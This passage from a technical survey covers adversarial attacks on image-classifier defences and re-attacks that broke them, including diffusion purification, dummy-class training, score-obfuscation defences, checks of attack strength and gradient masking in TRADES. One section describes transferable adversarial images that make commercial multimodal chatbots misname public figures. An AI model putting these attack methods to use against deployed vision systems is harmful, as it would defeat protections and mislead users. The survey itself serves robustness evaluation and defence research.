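Several networks that vote together might resist attack if they made different mistakes. Another 2019 defence, *Ensemble Diversity*, trains its networks to minimise

Σₘ L(fₘ) − α · H − β · V²,

where L(fₘ) is the usual loss of network m, H measures how evenly the ensemble's combined prediction is spread over the labels, and V is the volume spanned by the probabilities that the different networks give to the wrong labels. The volume is large when the networks disagree about which wrong answer is the most likely. Nothing here should hide gradients, so ordinary attacks ought to work. The designers ran a long list of them and reported 48.4% accuracy at a small budget, 0.01.

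The long list of attacks gave little extra assurance because several were near-copies of PGD. The designers ran those for only ten steps, each a tenth of the budget. Moving a pixel from one edge of the allowed range to the other takes twenty such steps, so PGD with a random start often could not finish. This would explain why, as Tramèr and colleagues noticed, a variant starting from the original picture did better than PGD. The designers did not comment on another odd result, that their ensemble appeared to beat the best adversarially trained network at a larger budget, 30.4% to 27.8%.

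Changing one or two of the attack's settings removed most of the reported robustness. Tripling the step size cut accuracy from 48% to 26%. Accuracy then fell to 20% with 50 steps, 10% with 250 steps, and 7% with three repeats per picture. For the pictures still classified correctly, Tramèr and colleagues switched to an attack that starts from a badly distorted, misclassified picture and moves along the border between right and wrong answers towards the original. This cut accuracy to 5%, and repeating it cut accuracy to 0%.

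### The other ten

| Defence | Result before the re-attack | Result after it |
|---|---|---|
| Generative classifiers | Some accuracy left even at 25/255 | 0% at 8/255 |
| Sparse Fourier transform | Over 75% with 55 pixels changed | 14.8 changed pixels are typically enough (15 with no defence) |
| New loss in place of cross-entropy | 24% | Under 0.5% |
| Error-correcting codes | 57% | Under 5% |
| Ensemble of low-precision networks | 13.5% at a budget of 0.1 | 1.5% at 0.031 |
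| Temporal dependency, for speech | Some attacks failed even without a budget | All succeed, with distortion of 46 (41 with no defence) |
| Mixup inference | About 57% | 43.9% |
| ME-Net, without and with adversarial training | 35% and 50% | 15% and 32% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training, two versions | 30% and 55% | 11% and 37% |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength | 8.5% to 32% of attacks succeed, depending on the loss | All succeed, none detected |

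A reader could have doubted some of these claims without running any code. The paper on the error-correcting scheme reported nearly 40% accuracy at an L-infinity budget of 0.5. That budget lets an attacker turn every picture into the same flat grey, so no classifier can do better than the 10% accuracy of guessing among ten classes. The sparse Fourier defence supposedly withstood changes to 55 pixels of a handwritten digit, although changing 25 is enough to make people read a different digit.

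Other errors were visible only in the code. The attack used to test *Turning a Weakness into a Strength* left the sign function out of the PGD update and stepped by the raw gradient. The raw gradient can be 0.00001 or smaller when a network is very confident, so the attack barely changed the image. The detector used the same faulty code to count PGD steps as a measure of an image's distance from the nearest decision boundary, so the mistake weakened the defence as well as the test.

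"Circumvented" covers a wide range of outcomes in this table. Mixup inference averages the network's scores over blends of the input with other pictures. The re-attack reduced its accuracy to 43.9%, about what its adversarially trained base network achieves alone (42.5%), so mixup inference added no measurable robustness but left the base network's intact. ME-Net deletes random pixels and reconstructs the picture. When the attackers removed that step and attacked the remaining network, they could not get its accuracy below 10%, even though it had no adversarial training. They took this as a sign that the designers' idea had some merit.

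Asymmetrical adversarial training came closest to surviving re-attack. It trains one detector per class on adversarial examples, and Tramèr and colleagues at first expected it to resist their attacks. They then found a flaw in the loss function of the designers' own attack, which raised the score of whichever wrong-class detector was highest. An attacker needs to fool only the detector for the label that the classifier outputs, so the designers' attack used part of its budget on the wrong detectors. Aiming at one target label at a time lowered the two versions' accuracy to 11% and 37%. More steps and restarts lowered accuracy by only another point, and the attackers thought it unlikely that anyone would get much further. The 37% is still below what plain adversarial training achieves.

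Carlini declined to answer the question in the title of *Are Adversarial Example Defenses Improving*, but wrote that authors had at least begun to attack their own defences, though almost always incorrectly. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that software could not do this work for defence authors, because a defence can always be built to stop any particular attack. A year later, *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) qualified this conclusion, since it showed that part of the work could be automated once specialists had shown how to do it. Its tool searches through combinations of losses, attack algorithms and ways of altering the network, all taken from earlier hand-made attacks. On 24 defences it did at least about as well as AutoAttack, a fixed set of standard attacks, and for ten it found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples.

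## Re-attacks on newer defences, 2022 to 2026

By 2020 the standard mistakes were well documented, so designers of later defences could learn from them. The defences that others re-attacked after 2022 still lost much of their claimed robustness, partly because of old mistakes and partly because the tests measured the wrong thing. The main cases are defences that clean images with a generative model, add decoy classes, or distort the scores that outsiders can see. Attackers also broke two defences from 2024, Sabre and *Ensemble everything everywhere*. Attackers again chose their own targets, so the results do not give a failure rate for the field.

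### Cleaning images with a diffusion model

A diffusion model is a neural network that has learned to remove random noise from pictures, a little at a time. Image generators start from pure noise and apply such a network repeatedly until a picture appears. Diffusion purification uses the network as a cleaner. Before classification, the defence mixes the picture x with noise,

x_noisy = √α · x + √(1 − α) · η,

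where η is a fresh draw of random noise and α, between 0 and 1, sets the mixture. The network then removes noise over many steps, and an ordinary classifier labels the result. DiffPure, from 2022, works this way. GDMP, from the same year, also steers each step towards the original picture so that the result keeps its content.

The noise is meant to mask the adversarial change, but it cannot do so alone. If α is 0.9 and brightness runs from −1 to 1, the noise in each value is about five times as large as a budget of 8/255. But random changes mostly cancel out while adversarial changes add up, so in the dog-and-truck classifier the adversarial change would still move the score about 11 times as far as the noise typically does. Any protection must therefore come from the cleaning steps or from their unpredictability. Adding much more noise would not solve the problem either. *DiffAttack* (2023)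 found that a long noising process lowers clean accuracy because the network restores pictures inaccurately, and that a short one makes the gradient easier to compute.

Diffusion-based purification became popular because it can protect an existing classifier without retraining it. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, were early to question the evidence for it. They pointed out that designers were testing purification with attacks that were often better suited to adversarially trained networks.

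### Why the gradient is hard to compute

PGD needs the gradient of the loss through the whole cleaning process. Each cleaning step runs a large network, and computing the gradient normally means keeping every intermediate value in memory until the backward pass is done. With dozens of steps, the computer runs out of memory.

BPDA is the attack on cleaning defences that needs the least computation. It computes gradients as if cleaning left the picture unchanged. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compared how different cleaning methods change unaltered pictures. Blurring and JPEG compression change them little, so the approximation works well, but diffusion models change them considerably, so BPDA follows a poor gradient and the attack becomes much weaker.

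Checkpointing avoids the approximation. The attacker stores only the picture after each cleaning step. The computer then works backwards through the steps, rerunning each one from its stored picture to compute that step's gradient, then discarding the intermediate results. This takes longer but gives the exact gradient, provided each rerun repeats the original step exactly. *ADBM* (2024) combined checkpointing with PGD and averaging over many random draws, after finding the earlier tests of DiffPure insufficient.

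In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) found faults in all the earlier checkpointing programs. A widely used software library rounded time values, so the network could run at slightly different noise levels in the backward pass than in the forward pass. Many tests averaged the gradient over too few draws, because the usual attack software cleaned copies of the picture one at a time. A more serious fault affected guided methods such as GDMP, which use the input picture as both the starting point and the guide. The guidance is itself a gradient, so differentiating it requires second derivatives, which standard software leaves out by default.

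MimicDiffusion, a later defence, starts from pure noise and uses the input only as a guide. An attacker who does not compute second derivatives gets no meaningful gradient. Its designers reported 92.67% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, which is implausible given that a good adversarially trained network keeps about 60%. Kassis and colleagues restored the missing gradient and reduced accuracy to 25.78%, even when the defence took a majority vote over 128 cleaned copies. As in 2018, the original attack had failed because it lacked a gradient, and the designers had wrongly credited the defence.

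### One random draw or many

Purification draws new noise every time, so the same picture can get the right label on one run and a wrong one on the next. Most early tests purified each finished adversarial example once and recorded the label. If a picture gets a wrong label in 20% of draws, it passes a single check 80% of the time. An attacker who submits it ten times fails only if all ten labels are right, which has a probability of 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If every test picture behaved like this, robust accuracy would be 80% with one submission per picture and about 11% with ten.

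In *DiffHammer*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) proposed a stricter rule for situations such as logins, where an attacker needs to succeed only once. They cleaned each picture ten times and counted it as robust only if the classifier was right every time. With DiffPure as the defence, their attack fooled the classifier after some cleanings but not others for 46.3% of the pictures, an inconsistency that a single check cannot detect.

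The strict rule lowers the score of any randomised defence, even with no attacker. DiffPure's answers on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures were right 91% of the time, but all ten draws were right for only 76.6% of the pictures. A single draw per picture gives a fair estimate of how often one answer is right, but it is misleading when an attacker can try again, as spammers usually can.

Kassis and colleagues suggest that the defence itself should clean several copies of the picture and output the most common label. In the example above, a vote over ten copies would give the right label more than 96% of the time. Voting is therefore a fairer test of whether the attacker has moved the picture to another class or only made the answer less stable.

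### What the re-attacks found

The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L-infinity budget of 8/255. The results within a row differ mainly in the gradient used, although the one-draw comparisons also use different attacks. Attacks and classifiers differ between rows.

| Defence | When a picture counts as broken | Earlier result | Kassis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | Wrong on one draw | 62.1% | 48.1% |
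| DiffPure | Wrong on any of 20 draws | 56.3% | 30.9% |
| DiffPure | Wrong on any of 10 draws, checked throughout the attack | 22.7% | 10.2% |
| GDMP | Wrong on one draw | 24.5% | 19.5% |
| GDMP | Wrong on any of 20 draws | 41.0% | 10.5% |
| GDMP | Wrong on any of 10 draws, checked throughout the attack | 27.5% | 7.8% |

The earlier results in the ten-draw rows come from Wang and colleagues, who were also attacking the defences. Their code used a faulty gradient approximation, so their figures, though low, were still too high. The attackers' code needed checking as much as the defenders' code, as it did with stochastic activation pruning.

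The two teams also disagree about why earlier attacks were weak. Wang and colleagues blame the averaging in EOT. If some draws are vulnerable to one change to the picture and others to a different one, the average gradient may not lead to either change. Their selective attack estimates which draws share a weakness, gives those draws more weight and largely ignores the rest. Kassis and colleagues reply that the ordinary attack does just as well with correct gradients, but their own data are mixed. On DiffPure, under the any-of-ten rule, the ordinary attack left 17.2% accuracy and the selective attack 10.2%. They attribute this gap of 18 pictures out of 256 to chance. On GDMP with majority voting, the ordinary attack was clearly better, leaving 16.8% accuracy compared with 25.4% for the selective attack.

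Neither team reduced DiffPure's accuracy to zero within the L-infinity budget. It kept about 39% with majority voting over ten copies, and Wang and colleagues found that its single answers were right 42.5% of the time under their best attack. DiffPure is therefore somewhat robust, but much less so than a good adversarially trained network. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) traces this robustness mainly to randomness. When the attacker knew the random draws in advance, the purification did little to remove the adversarial change. A defender may legitimately keep fresh random numbers secret, so this protection is genuine, but an attacker can weaken it by averaging over enough draws.

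Putting a purifier in front of a robust network usually makes it less robust. Wang and colleagues tested an adversarially trained network that kept 60.0% accuracy on its own. Behind DiffPure, its accuracy on a single draw fell to 51.8% under the most effective attack, and it classified about 35% of the pictures correctly on all ten draws. Thermometer encoding and k-winners-take-all had also weakened adversarial training.

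A second attack by Kassis and colleagues cut the accuracy of purification defences to between 0% and 3.1%, even with majority voting. It spreads changes smoothly over neighbouring pixels, whereas PGD alters each pixel separately and produces a fine grain that noise easily masks. The attack limits its changes by LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two pictures look to people, instead of by the largest change to any pixel (L-infinity). The result therefore does not refute claims about L-infinity changes, but it does matter for DiffPure, whose designers had also tested it against an attack without an L-infinity limit. *TARO* (2026) repeated the smooth attack and measured 0.0% accuracy for two standard purifiers. The paper reports much better results for its new purifier, but those come from its designers' own tests.

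### Dummy classes

Adversarial training forces a network to give a picture and its altered versions the same label, which tends to lower clean accuracy. DUCAT, a defence that Yanyun Wang and four co-authors proposed in 2024, relaxes this requirement. For a problem with K classes, the network has 2K outputs, and each real class y has a dummy partner numbered y + K. Training steers the network towards labelling clean pictures y and adversarial ones y + K. In use, the defence converts dummy labels back to their real partners, so "dummy dog" becomes "dog".

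Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, showed that ordinary attacks aim at the wrong thing here. Let zᵢ be the network's score for label i. A standard attack tries to achieve

z_y − max_{i≠y} zᵢ < 0,

so that any other label beats the true one. Suppose a dog picture scores 5 for "dog", 6 for "dummy dog" and 1 for "truck". The left side is −1 and the condition holds, but the defence still answers "dog". To change the answer, the attacker needs

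max(z_y, z_{y+K}) − max_{i∉{y, y+K}} zᵢ < 0.

Here the left side is 6 − 1 = 5, so the attack is nowhere near success.

A test that counts any label other than y as an error therefore misjudges the defence. If the tester reads the raw label, "dummy dog" counts as a mistake and the defence looks worse than it is. Reading the translated label makes "dummy dog" count as correct, but the defence then looks better than it is, because the attack produced a harmless label when it might have been able to produce "truck" instead. Yu and colleagues describe inflated scores of this second kind.

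Their attack lowers both safe scores together. It uses PGD-like steps to raise

α · L(z, y) + (1 − α) · L(z, y + K), with α = 1 / (1 + exp(−c(z_y − z_{y+K}))),

where L is the cross-entropy loss (after a rescaling of the scores that prevents rounding errors) and c is a constant. The weight α puts more effort into whichever of the two labels currently scores higher. A hard switch, which attacks only the higher one, worked less well.

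| Training method combined with DUCAT | AutoAttack | DAWA, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 58.6% | 29.5% |
| MART | 50.2% | 39.8% |
| Consistency training | 57.2% | 31.3% |

These are robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 for perturbations of up to 8/255. On the first model, DAWA needed at most three steps to beat the result AutoAttack reached after 4,900. All three models ended below the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues measured for plain adversarial training in 2017, but that measurement used a different network and a weaker attack.

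Conventional tests had already shown one warning sign. PGD with cross-entropy left the first model with 62.7% accuracy, while an attack on the margin between the true label and the highest-scoring other label left it with 73.0%. That other label is usually the dummy label, so the margin attack probably pushed inputs towards it. The success rule no longer matched the classifier, which was a new problem, but Carlini and Wagner had used the same remedy in 2017, when they combined a classifier and its detector in one loss.

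### Hiding the scores from people who can only query

Some defences address only attackers who can send images to a model and read its scores. Without access to gradients, these attackers work by trial and error. They make a small random change to the image and keep it if it narrows the gap between the true label's score and the highest other score. When the gap falls below zero, the model misclassifies the image.

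A 2022 defence called Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA) keeps the predicted label but falsifies the gap between the top two class scores. Its first version divides the possible gaps into intervals of length τ and reverses the order within each. With τ = 6, a true gap of 4 is displayed as 2 and a true gap of 3 is displayed as 3, so an attacker who narrows the true gap from 4 to 3 sees it widen. After a reviewer's comment, AAA's designers recognised that an attacker could maximise the displayed gap instead. They replaced the reversal with a wave-shaped function, under which the displayed gap rises with the true gap in some places and falls in others, and claimed that this version withstood adaptive attacks.

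Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, broke both versions of AAA. Their attacker starts by minimising the displayed gap, then switches between maximising and minimising it each time progress stops. They used Square Attack, a strong query attack, on 1,000 ImageNet pictures with an L-infinity budget of 0.05 and 2,500 queries per picture. On one network, alternating cut accuracy from 79.9% to 17.5% for the first version and from 61.7% to 41.5% for the second. AAA's designers had considered an adaptive attacker, but only one with a single fixed response, a mistake that Tramèr and colleagues found in many papers.

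Fu and colleagues then propose a defence of their own. It cuts each interval into thin slices and assigns them alternately to two branches. For a true gap L between 0 and 6, with their settings, the displayed gap is

1.8 + 0.7L on the upper branch, or 1.8 − 0.3L on the lower branch.

If an image has a true gap of 4 and falls on the upper branch, the attacker sees a value of 4.6. A slightly better image, with a true gap of 3.9, may fall on the lower branch and give a value of 0.63, which looks like a large improvement. From there, any image in the interval with a still smaller true gap gives a larger value, so the attacker rejects it and gets stuck.

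The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, the standard attack almost never succeeds against a randomised version, even with unlimited queries. If one step can change the gap by at most 0.5, the attack's chance of success is at most 0.5¹¹, or about 0.05%. In the paper's experiments, however, the standard attack succeeded on 28% of the pictures for one network, WideResNet. So either many pictures start with a gap below 6, which the theorem does not cover, or single steps change the gap by much more than 0.5.

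The adaptive tests are also less reassuring than they look. Fu and colleagues tried four tactics, all based on Square Attack, and took the lowest accuracy as the worst case. For WideResNet this was 60.9%, from a tactic that sometimes accepts worse pictures to escape traps. This tactic is too weak to reveal much about the defence, because it leaves 58.1% accuracy even on the undefended network, where the standard attack leaves 1.6%.

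None of the four tactics uses the formula, which an attacker can invert. The upper branch produces only values from 1.8 to 6 and the lower branch only values from 0 to 1.8, so an attacker can tell the branch from the displayed number. A displayed 4.6 means (4.6 − 1.8)/0.7 = 4, and a displayed 0.63 means (1.8 − 0.63)/0.3 = 3.9. The same method works for the other intervals. Anyone who knows the two constants behind these numbers can recover the true gap and, in principle, run the standard attack as if the defence were absent. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a tester must assume that the attacker knows these constants.

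The only attacks on the new defence that the paper reports are by its designers. They acknowledge that it has no effect on attackers who use only the final label, because it never changes the label. For the same reason, it cannot stop adversarial examples made using another model.

### Images that mislead commercial models

Attackers can fool current commercial chatbots that accept images without access to their weights or scores. Zhang and colleagues altered each picture until several public image models represented it much like a chosen target picture. In 90 tests on pictures of public figures, four models failed to name the real person 84% to 96% of the time and named the attacker's chosen person 22% to 54% of the time. The lower figures are stronger evidence that the attacker controlled the answer, since a model may fail to recognise someone for other reasons.

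The attacks have limits. Prominent text in a picture makes them harder, because the models read it well, and an attentive viewer can sometimes see the changes in high-resolution images. Zhang and colleagues also chose suitable pictures by hand. But their basic method sets only a lower bound on what an attacker can do. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) describes a stronger method, developed in the autumn of 2026, when the commercial models in use included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The method matches details in parts of the picture as well as the overall content, and varies brightness and colour so that the change depends less on any one image model. Jia, Qin and colleagues report that it consistently outperforms earlier transfer attacks on both open and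 closed models.

These results show that keeping a model's weights secret gives limited protection when public models have similar weaknesses. They do not refute a published defence, because the attackers were not testing a stated claim of robustness. Zhang and colleagues add that a defence that stopped 95% of attempts would still leave a practical problem, because an attacker can make many versions of a picture, test them on a private account and publish only one that works.

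## Checking whether an attack was strong enough

In most of the cases so far, nobody noticed that an attack was weak until a specialist wrote a stronger one, sometimes years later. A tester can find out sooner by looking for results that a working attack could not produce, or by trying the attack on a model with a known weakness.

### Impossible results

In 2019, Carlini and colleagues compiled a list of checks from evaluations that had gone wrong. Many of these checks apply the principle that an attacker who can do everything another attacker can, and more, should never do worse.

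A budget of 8/255 permits every change that a budget of 4/255 permits, so accuracy under attack must not rise as the budget grows. With no limit, the attacker can replace the picture with one from another class, so accuracy must reach zero. If it doesn't, the attack is getting stuck, and its results at small budgets are suspect too. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend plotting accuracy against the budget until accuracy reaches zero. On CIFAR-10, accuracy should already be low at an L-infinity budget of 0.2, because changes that large make most pictures unrecognisable.

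An attack with many steps should beat an attack with one, because it can adjust its direction at each step. If it does worse, smaller steps may help. Once there are enough steps, doubling the number should not change the result. White-box attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet at 8/255 generally converge within 100 to 1,000 steps, although researchers have sometimes needed a million. Carlini and colleagues see little reason to stop early, because few realistic attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000.

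A white-box attacker can ignore the gradients and run any black-box attack. So if an attack without gradients, or one transferred from another model, succeeds where PGD fails, the defence is probably masking its gradients. Thermometer encoding failed this check in its designers' own results. Evaluators need to compare the attacks image by image, because averages can hide such cases. Even random guessing is worth trying, with a few hundred thousand random changes to each of about a hundred images.

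Other checks disable part of the defence. If a defence makes random choices, the attack should succeed once the tester fixes those choices. It should also succeed once the tester removes the protective component. If it still fails, something other than the intended protection is blocking it. Testers should also measure how much the attack changes the input, because an attack that exceeds the budget looks stronger than it is, as happened with one published attack.

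Carlini and colleagues call their own list "neither necessary nor sufficient". They expected some useless defences to satisfy every item, and they noted that adversarial training, one of the strongest defences they knew of, did not.

Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, show how a gradient-based check can fail. They placed a small image-cleaning network in front of an already trained classifier and trained only the new network, with a small learning rate and for at most one pass through the data. This front end barely changes the image and contains no rounding or other step that would obviously destroy gradients. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, it raised accuracy under PGD from 0% to 88%. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, reduced accuracy to 1%, showing that the front end had masked the gradients.

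They then repeated the experiment with classifiers that had received light adversarial training, and built an ensemble that picks one of three such models at random for each query. The table gives accuracy on 500 CIFAR-10 images at a budget of 8/255.

| Model | No attack | After AutoAttack's gradient attacks | After adding Square Attack | Attack made without the front end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 95.2% | 92.4% | 41.0% | 15.2% |
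| Random choice of three | 94.4% | 92.4% | 90.8% | 18.2% |

Square Attack compares scores from one query to the next, and switching randomly between models makes that comparison unreliable. The warning it gave for the single model therefore almost disappears for the ensemble, even though the ensemble is not meaningfully more robust. Two other checks still worked. Adversarial examples made on the bare classifiers transferred easily, and the accuracy of models with the front end stayed above zero even at a budget of 1, which lets the attacker replace the whole picture.

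### Watching the attack run

These checks compare results after an attack has finished. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) presents software that inspects the attack while it runs and looks for six kinds of failure.

| Failure | What triggers the indicator | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No usable gradient | The gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error | BPDA |
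| Unstable loss | The loss differs by 10% or more, on average, at 100 random points within an L2 distance of 0.001 | Averaging, as in EOT |
| Discarded success | The last point fails, but an earlier one fooled the model | Keep the best point |
| Unfinished search | At least 1% of the total improvement came in the last ten steps | More steps or larger ones |
| Wrong target | The attack fools a stand-in for the defence but not the defence itself | Attack the whole defence |
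| Stuck search | The attack fails even with an unlimited budget | Change the loss |

Pintor and colleagues found that a programming error in the PGD code of the four most widely used attack libraries could discard adversarial examples. The code returned the final image even if it failed to fool the model and an earlier one had succeeded. In the original test of the k-winners-take-all defence, PGD had found and then discarded an adversarial example for 23% of the images.

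Pintor and colleagues tried the indicators on seven defences, with 100 images each. At least one indicator triggered on every original test. After the suggested repairs to the tests, accuracies that had ranged from 32% to 95% fell to between 0% and 9%. The 9% belonged to k-winners-take-all, where two indicators still triggered, a correct sign that a stronger attack, such as that of Tramèr and colleagues, could lower it further. No indicator triggered on an adversarially trained network that kept 48% accuracy. These are good results, but Pintor and colleagues had picked defences whose original tests they knew to be wrong, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often the indicators would catch an unfamiliar mistake.

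Pintor and colleagues also ran two versions of APGD on six newer models reputed to be robust. With no limit on perturbation size, the attacks failed on at least two of ten images for every model, and on all ten for one. They call these evaluations unreliable. That seems too strong, since an attack that stalls far from the original image can still search effectively within 8/255 of it. These failures are a reason to try another loss, but they do not show that the models' robustness is false.

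The software can suggest changing the loss or attacking the whole defence, but a person still has to work out how. AutoAttack, which now prints warnings when it detects random outputs or zero gradients, has much the same limit.

### Planting adversarial examples

An attack can show no known symptom of failure and still miss adversarial examples. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) proposed a more direct test. The tester alters the defended network so that adversarial examples certainly exist, then checks whether the attack finds one. For each test image x, the procedure is as follows.

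1. Draw random points around x, some well inside the budget and some exactly at its limit.
2. Run them through the defended network, stopping before the last layer, and record the outputs.
3. Train a new last layer to give x and the inner points one label and the points at the limit another. If it cannot separate them perfectly, skip the image.
4. Run the defence's original attack on the modified network, starting from x.

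Every point at the limit is now an adversarial example for x. Only the last layer has changed, so anything that hindered the attack on the original network should hinder it here too. The score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds, and Zimmermann and colleagues require at least 95%.

The test must be neither too easy nor too hard. If random guessing finds the planted examples about as often as the attack does, passing doesn't show that the attack is strong. Moving the border between the two labels closer to the planted points makes the test harder. The original PGD attack left one defence with 32.3% accuracy, APGD left it with 8.2% and a third attack left it with 0.7%. As the test became harder, the two weaker attacks began to fail while the strongest kept a perfect score, so the test ranked the attacks correctly in this case.

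Detectors need two versions of the test. In the first, the attack has to find planted examples that the detector accepts, and in the second, examples that it rejects. An attack that ignores the detector may pass one version by luck but is unlikely to pass both.

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to thirteen published defences whose original evaluations had all been too weak, and it flagged eleven. Two of those eleven had never been broken before. For one, the original attack found a planted example for only 4% of the images, because a setting let some of the network's internal averages change during the attack. With that setting corrected and 75 steps instead of 20, the attack found one for every image, and the defence's accuracy fell from 60.15% to 1% or less. The other was a detector whose designers had attacked only the classifier behind it. A new attack on both parts reduced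 its accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

Two evaluations wrongly passed the planted test. In one, random guessing succeeded on more than 75% of the images, and the researchers could not make the test harder. In the other, the attack itself worked, but its designers had set it to move away from the label the network predicted instead of the true label. On images the network already got wrong, the attack sometimes corrected the error. The test could not reveal this because the modified network always labels the starting image correctly.

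A failed test does not prove that a defence is weak, either. Zimmermann and colleagues compare a robustness claim to a theorem and its evaluation to the proof. A reader who finds an error in a proof can reject it without disproving the theorem. Likewise, they want a failed test to be enough to set a robustness claim aside, even if nobody has broken the defence. This would shift much of the work from attackers to designers, which seems fair given that most such claims have been refuted. But the test can be strict. Four of the improved attacks also failed it, even though they had already greatly reduced the robustness of the defences they targeted.

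### Comparing attacks with one another

A tester also has to choose which attack to run and which implementation of it to use. Published comparisons are a poor guide because the inventors of each new attack choose the models and settings on which it beats earlier ones. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks under common rules against nine networks, five for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet. Each attack could make at most 2,000 forward and backward passes in total per image, enough for about 1,000 ordinary PGD steps.

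For each attack, they plotted accuracy against the perturbation budget and measured the area A under the curve. A better attack lowers accuracy sooner and leaves a smaller area. They then built an ideal attack by taking, for every image, the smallest successful change that any of the attacks had found. If A* is the area under the ideal curve, ρ the clean accuracy and ε₀ the budget at which the ideal attack reaches zero accuracy, the "optimality" of an attack on that network is

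(ρ · ε₀ − A) / (ρ · ε₀ − A*).

Suppose clean accuracy is 90% and the ideal attack lowers it in a straight line to zero at a budget of 0.1. Then ρ · ε₀ is 0.09 and A* is 0.045. An attack that needs changes twice as large for every image still leaves 45% accuracy at 0.1, so A is 0.0675 and the attack's score is (0.09 − 0.0675)/(0.09 − 0.045), or 50%. An attack that never lowers accuracy scores 0%, and one that matches the ideal scores 100%.

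Cinà and colleagues' scores for APGD, 90.9% in one library and 26% in another, are for attacks on CIFAR-10 limited by L1 distance, the sum of all the changes. They traced the gap to one setting, the number of restarts. The weaker version restarts five times and the better one starts only once. Restarts normally help an attack, but here they used up the allowance of 2,000 passes before the program could search at smaller budgets. The 26% therefore partly reflects the benchmark's cap on passes, and a tester without that cap might see a smaller difference. Under L-infinity, the usual distance in this field, the same two libraries scored 77.5% and 97.5%.

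An attack's original code can be weaker than a library's version of it. On ImageNet under L-infinity, the original APGD code scored 39.1% and a library's version scored 97%. The original used cross-entropy loss, while the library used a loss based on differences between the network's output scores.

No attack reached 100% on average across the networks, which supports the advice to combine several attacks. But the ideal attack is only the best of those in the benchmark, all of which use gradients. If a defence masked its gradients well enough to stop all of them equally, the attacks could all score highly and still miss most of the adversarial examples.

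### Masking in ordinary adversarial training

Adversarial training has been the main exception to the record of failure, and testers often assume that its gradients are sound. *TRADES*, a widely used variant from 2019, trains the network to minimise the average of

L(θ, x, y) + β · max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of KL( f(x) ‖ f(x + δ) ).

The first term is the usual loss on the clean picture. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the network's probabilities for the altered picture, f(x + δ), differ from those for the clean one, and β sets the weight of this difference. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) listed TRADES among the methods that do not suffer from masking.

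Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, found that PGD sometimes overestimates the robustness of networks trained with TRADES. They trained networks on CIFAR-100, a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes, and changed only the random seed between runs. One network had 24.4% accuracy under ten steps of PGD and 20.3% under AutoAttack, while another had 28.7% under PGD but only 10.4% under AutoAttack. Square Attack alone reduced the second network's accuracy to 12.2%, well below its accuracy under PGD, which is the classic sign of gradient masking. A researcher who used PGD to choose between the two would have picked the second, which had about half the first's accuracy under AutoAttack.

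Li and colleagues then varied the settings and trained ten networks for each combination. They counted a network as masked if its accuracy was at least eight points lower under Square Attack than under PGD.

| β | 128 images per batch | 256 images per batch | 512 images per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 of 10 masked | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 3 | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 6 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

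Larger weight updates also made masking more common. But the problem is narrower than these figures suggest. On CIFAR-10, with 256 images per batch, masking appeared in one of six runs at β = 1 and in none at 3 or 6. The runs in the table also used a constant update size. When the researchers reduced the size during training, as is common, none of the three runs at β = 3 showed masking. All three runs at β = 1 still did, with 4.8% accuracy under AutoAttack compared with 28.8% under PGD.

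To follow the masking during training, Li and colleagues used a measure called the first-order stationary condition (FOSC). If xₖ is the image where the attack stopped, then

FOSC = max over allowed x′ of (x′ − xₖ) · ∇ₓ L(xₖ).

FOSC is the extra loss that the gradient at xₖ predicts is still achievable within the budget. On the linear dog-and-truck classifier, PGD ends with every value moved as far as the budget allows in the direction that increases the loss, so FOSC is zero. A high value means that the attack stopped while its gradient still predicted that the loss could increase. FOSC is also zero when the gradient is zero, so it would miss the masking caused by rounding. It is a graded measure, which fits the view of Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, that networks mask their gradients to different degrees.

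In the masked runs, FOSC rose sharply while accuracy under PGD hardly changed. The network sometimes classified the altered training images more accurately than the clean ones. Li and colleagues think the network had adapted to the training attack by making its loss too rugged for gradients to guide the attack. Some runs recovered by themselves after an unusually large update. The researchers imitated this by adding random noise to the images in ten batches whenever FOSC passed a threshold. This raised average accuracy under AutoAttack from 12.9% to 20.0%, about the level of the normal runs.

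### When every check passes

By 2026, some researchers were applying such checks to their own results. *When Normalization Selects the Sign* (2026), a study of quantum attention models, allows a claim of robustness only if the results pass four checks. PGD must succeed with a huge budget, do better than a random change, and reach at least as high a loss as a gradient-free attack. The loss must also not fall as the budget grows. All 50 sets of results passed, but each set was checked on a single example chosen in advance. The last check could not fail, because the researchers carried the best result from each budget over to the larger ones, which kept the reported loss from going down. In separate PGD runs, which they also report, the loss went down in 5 of 40 cases.

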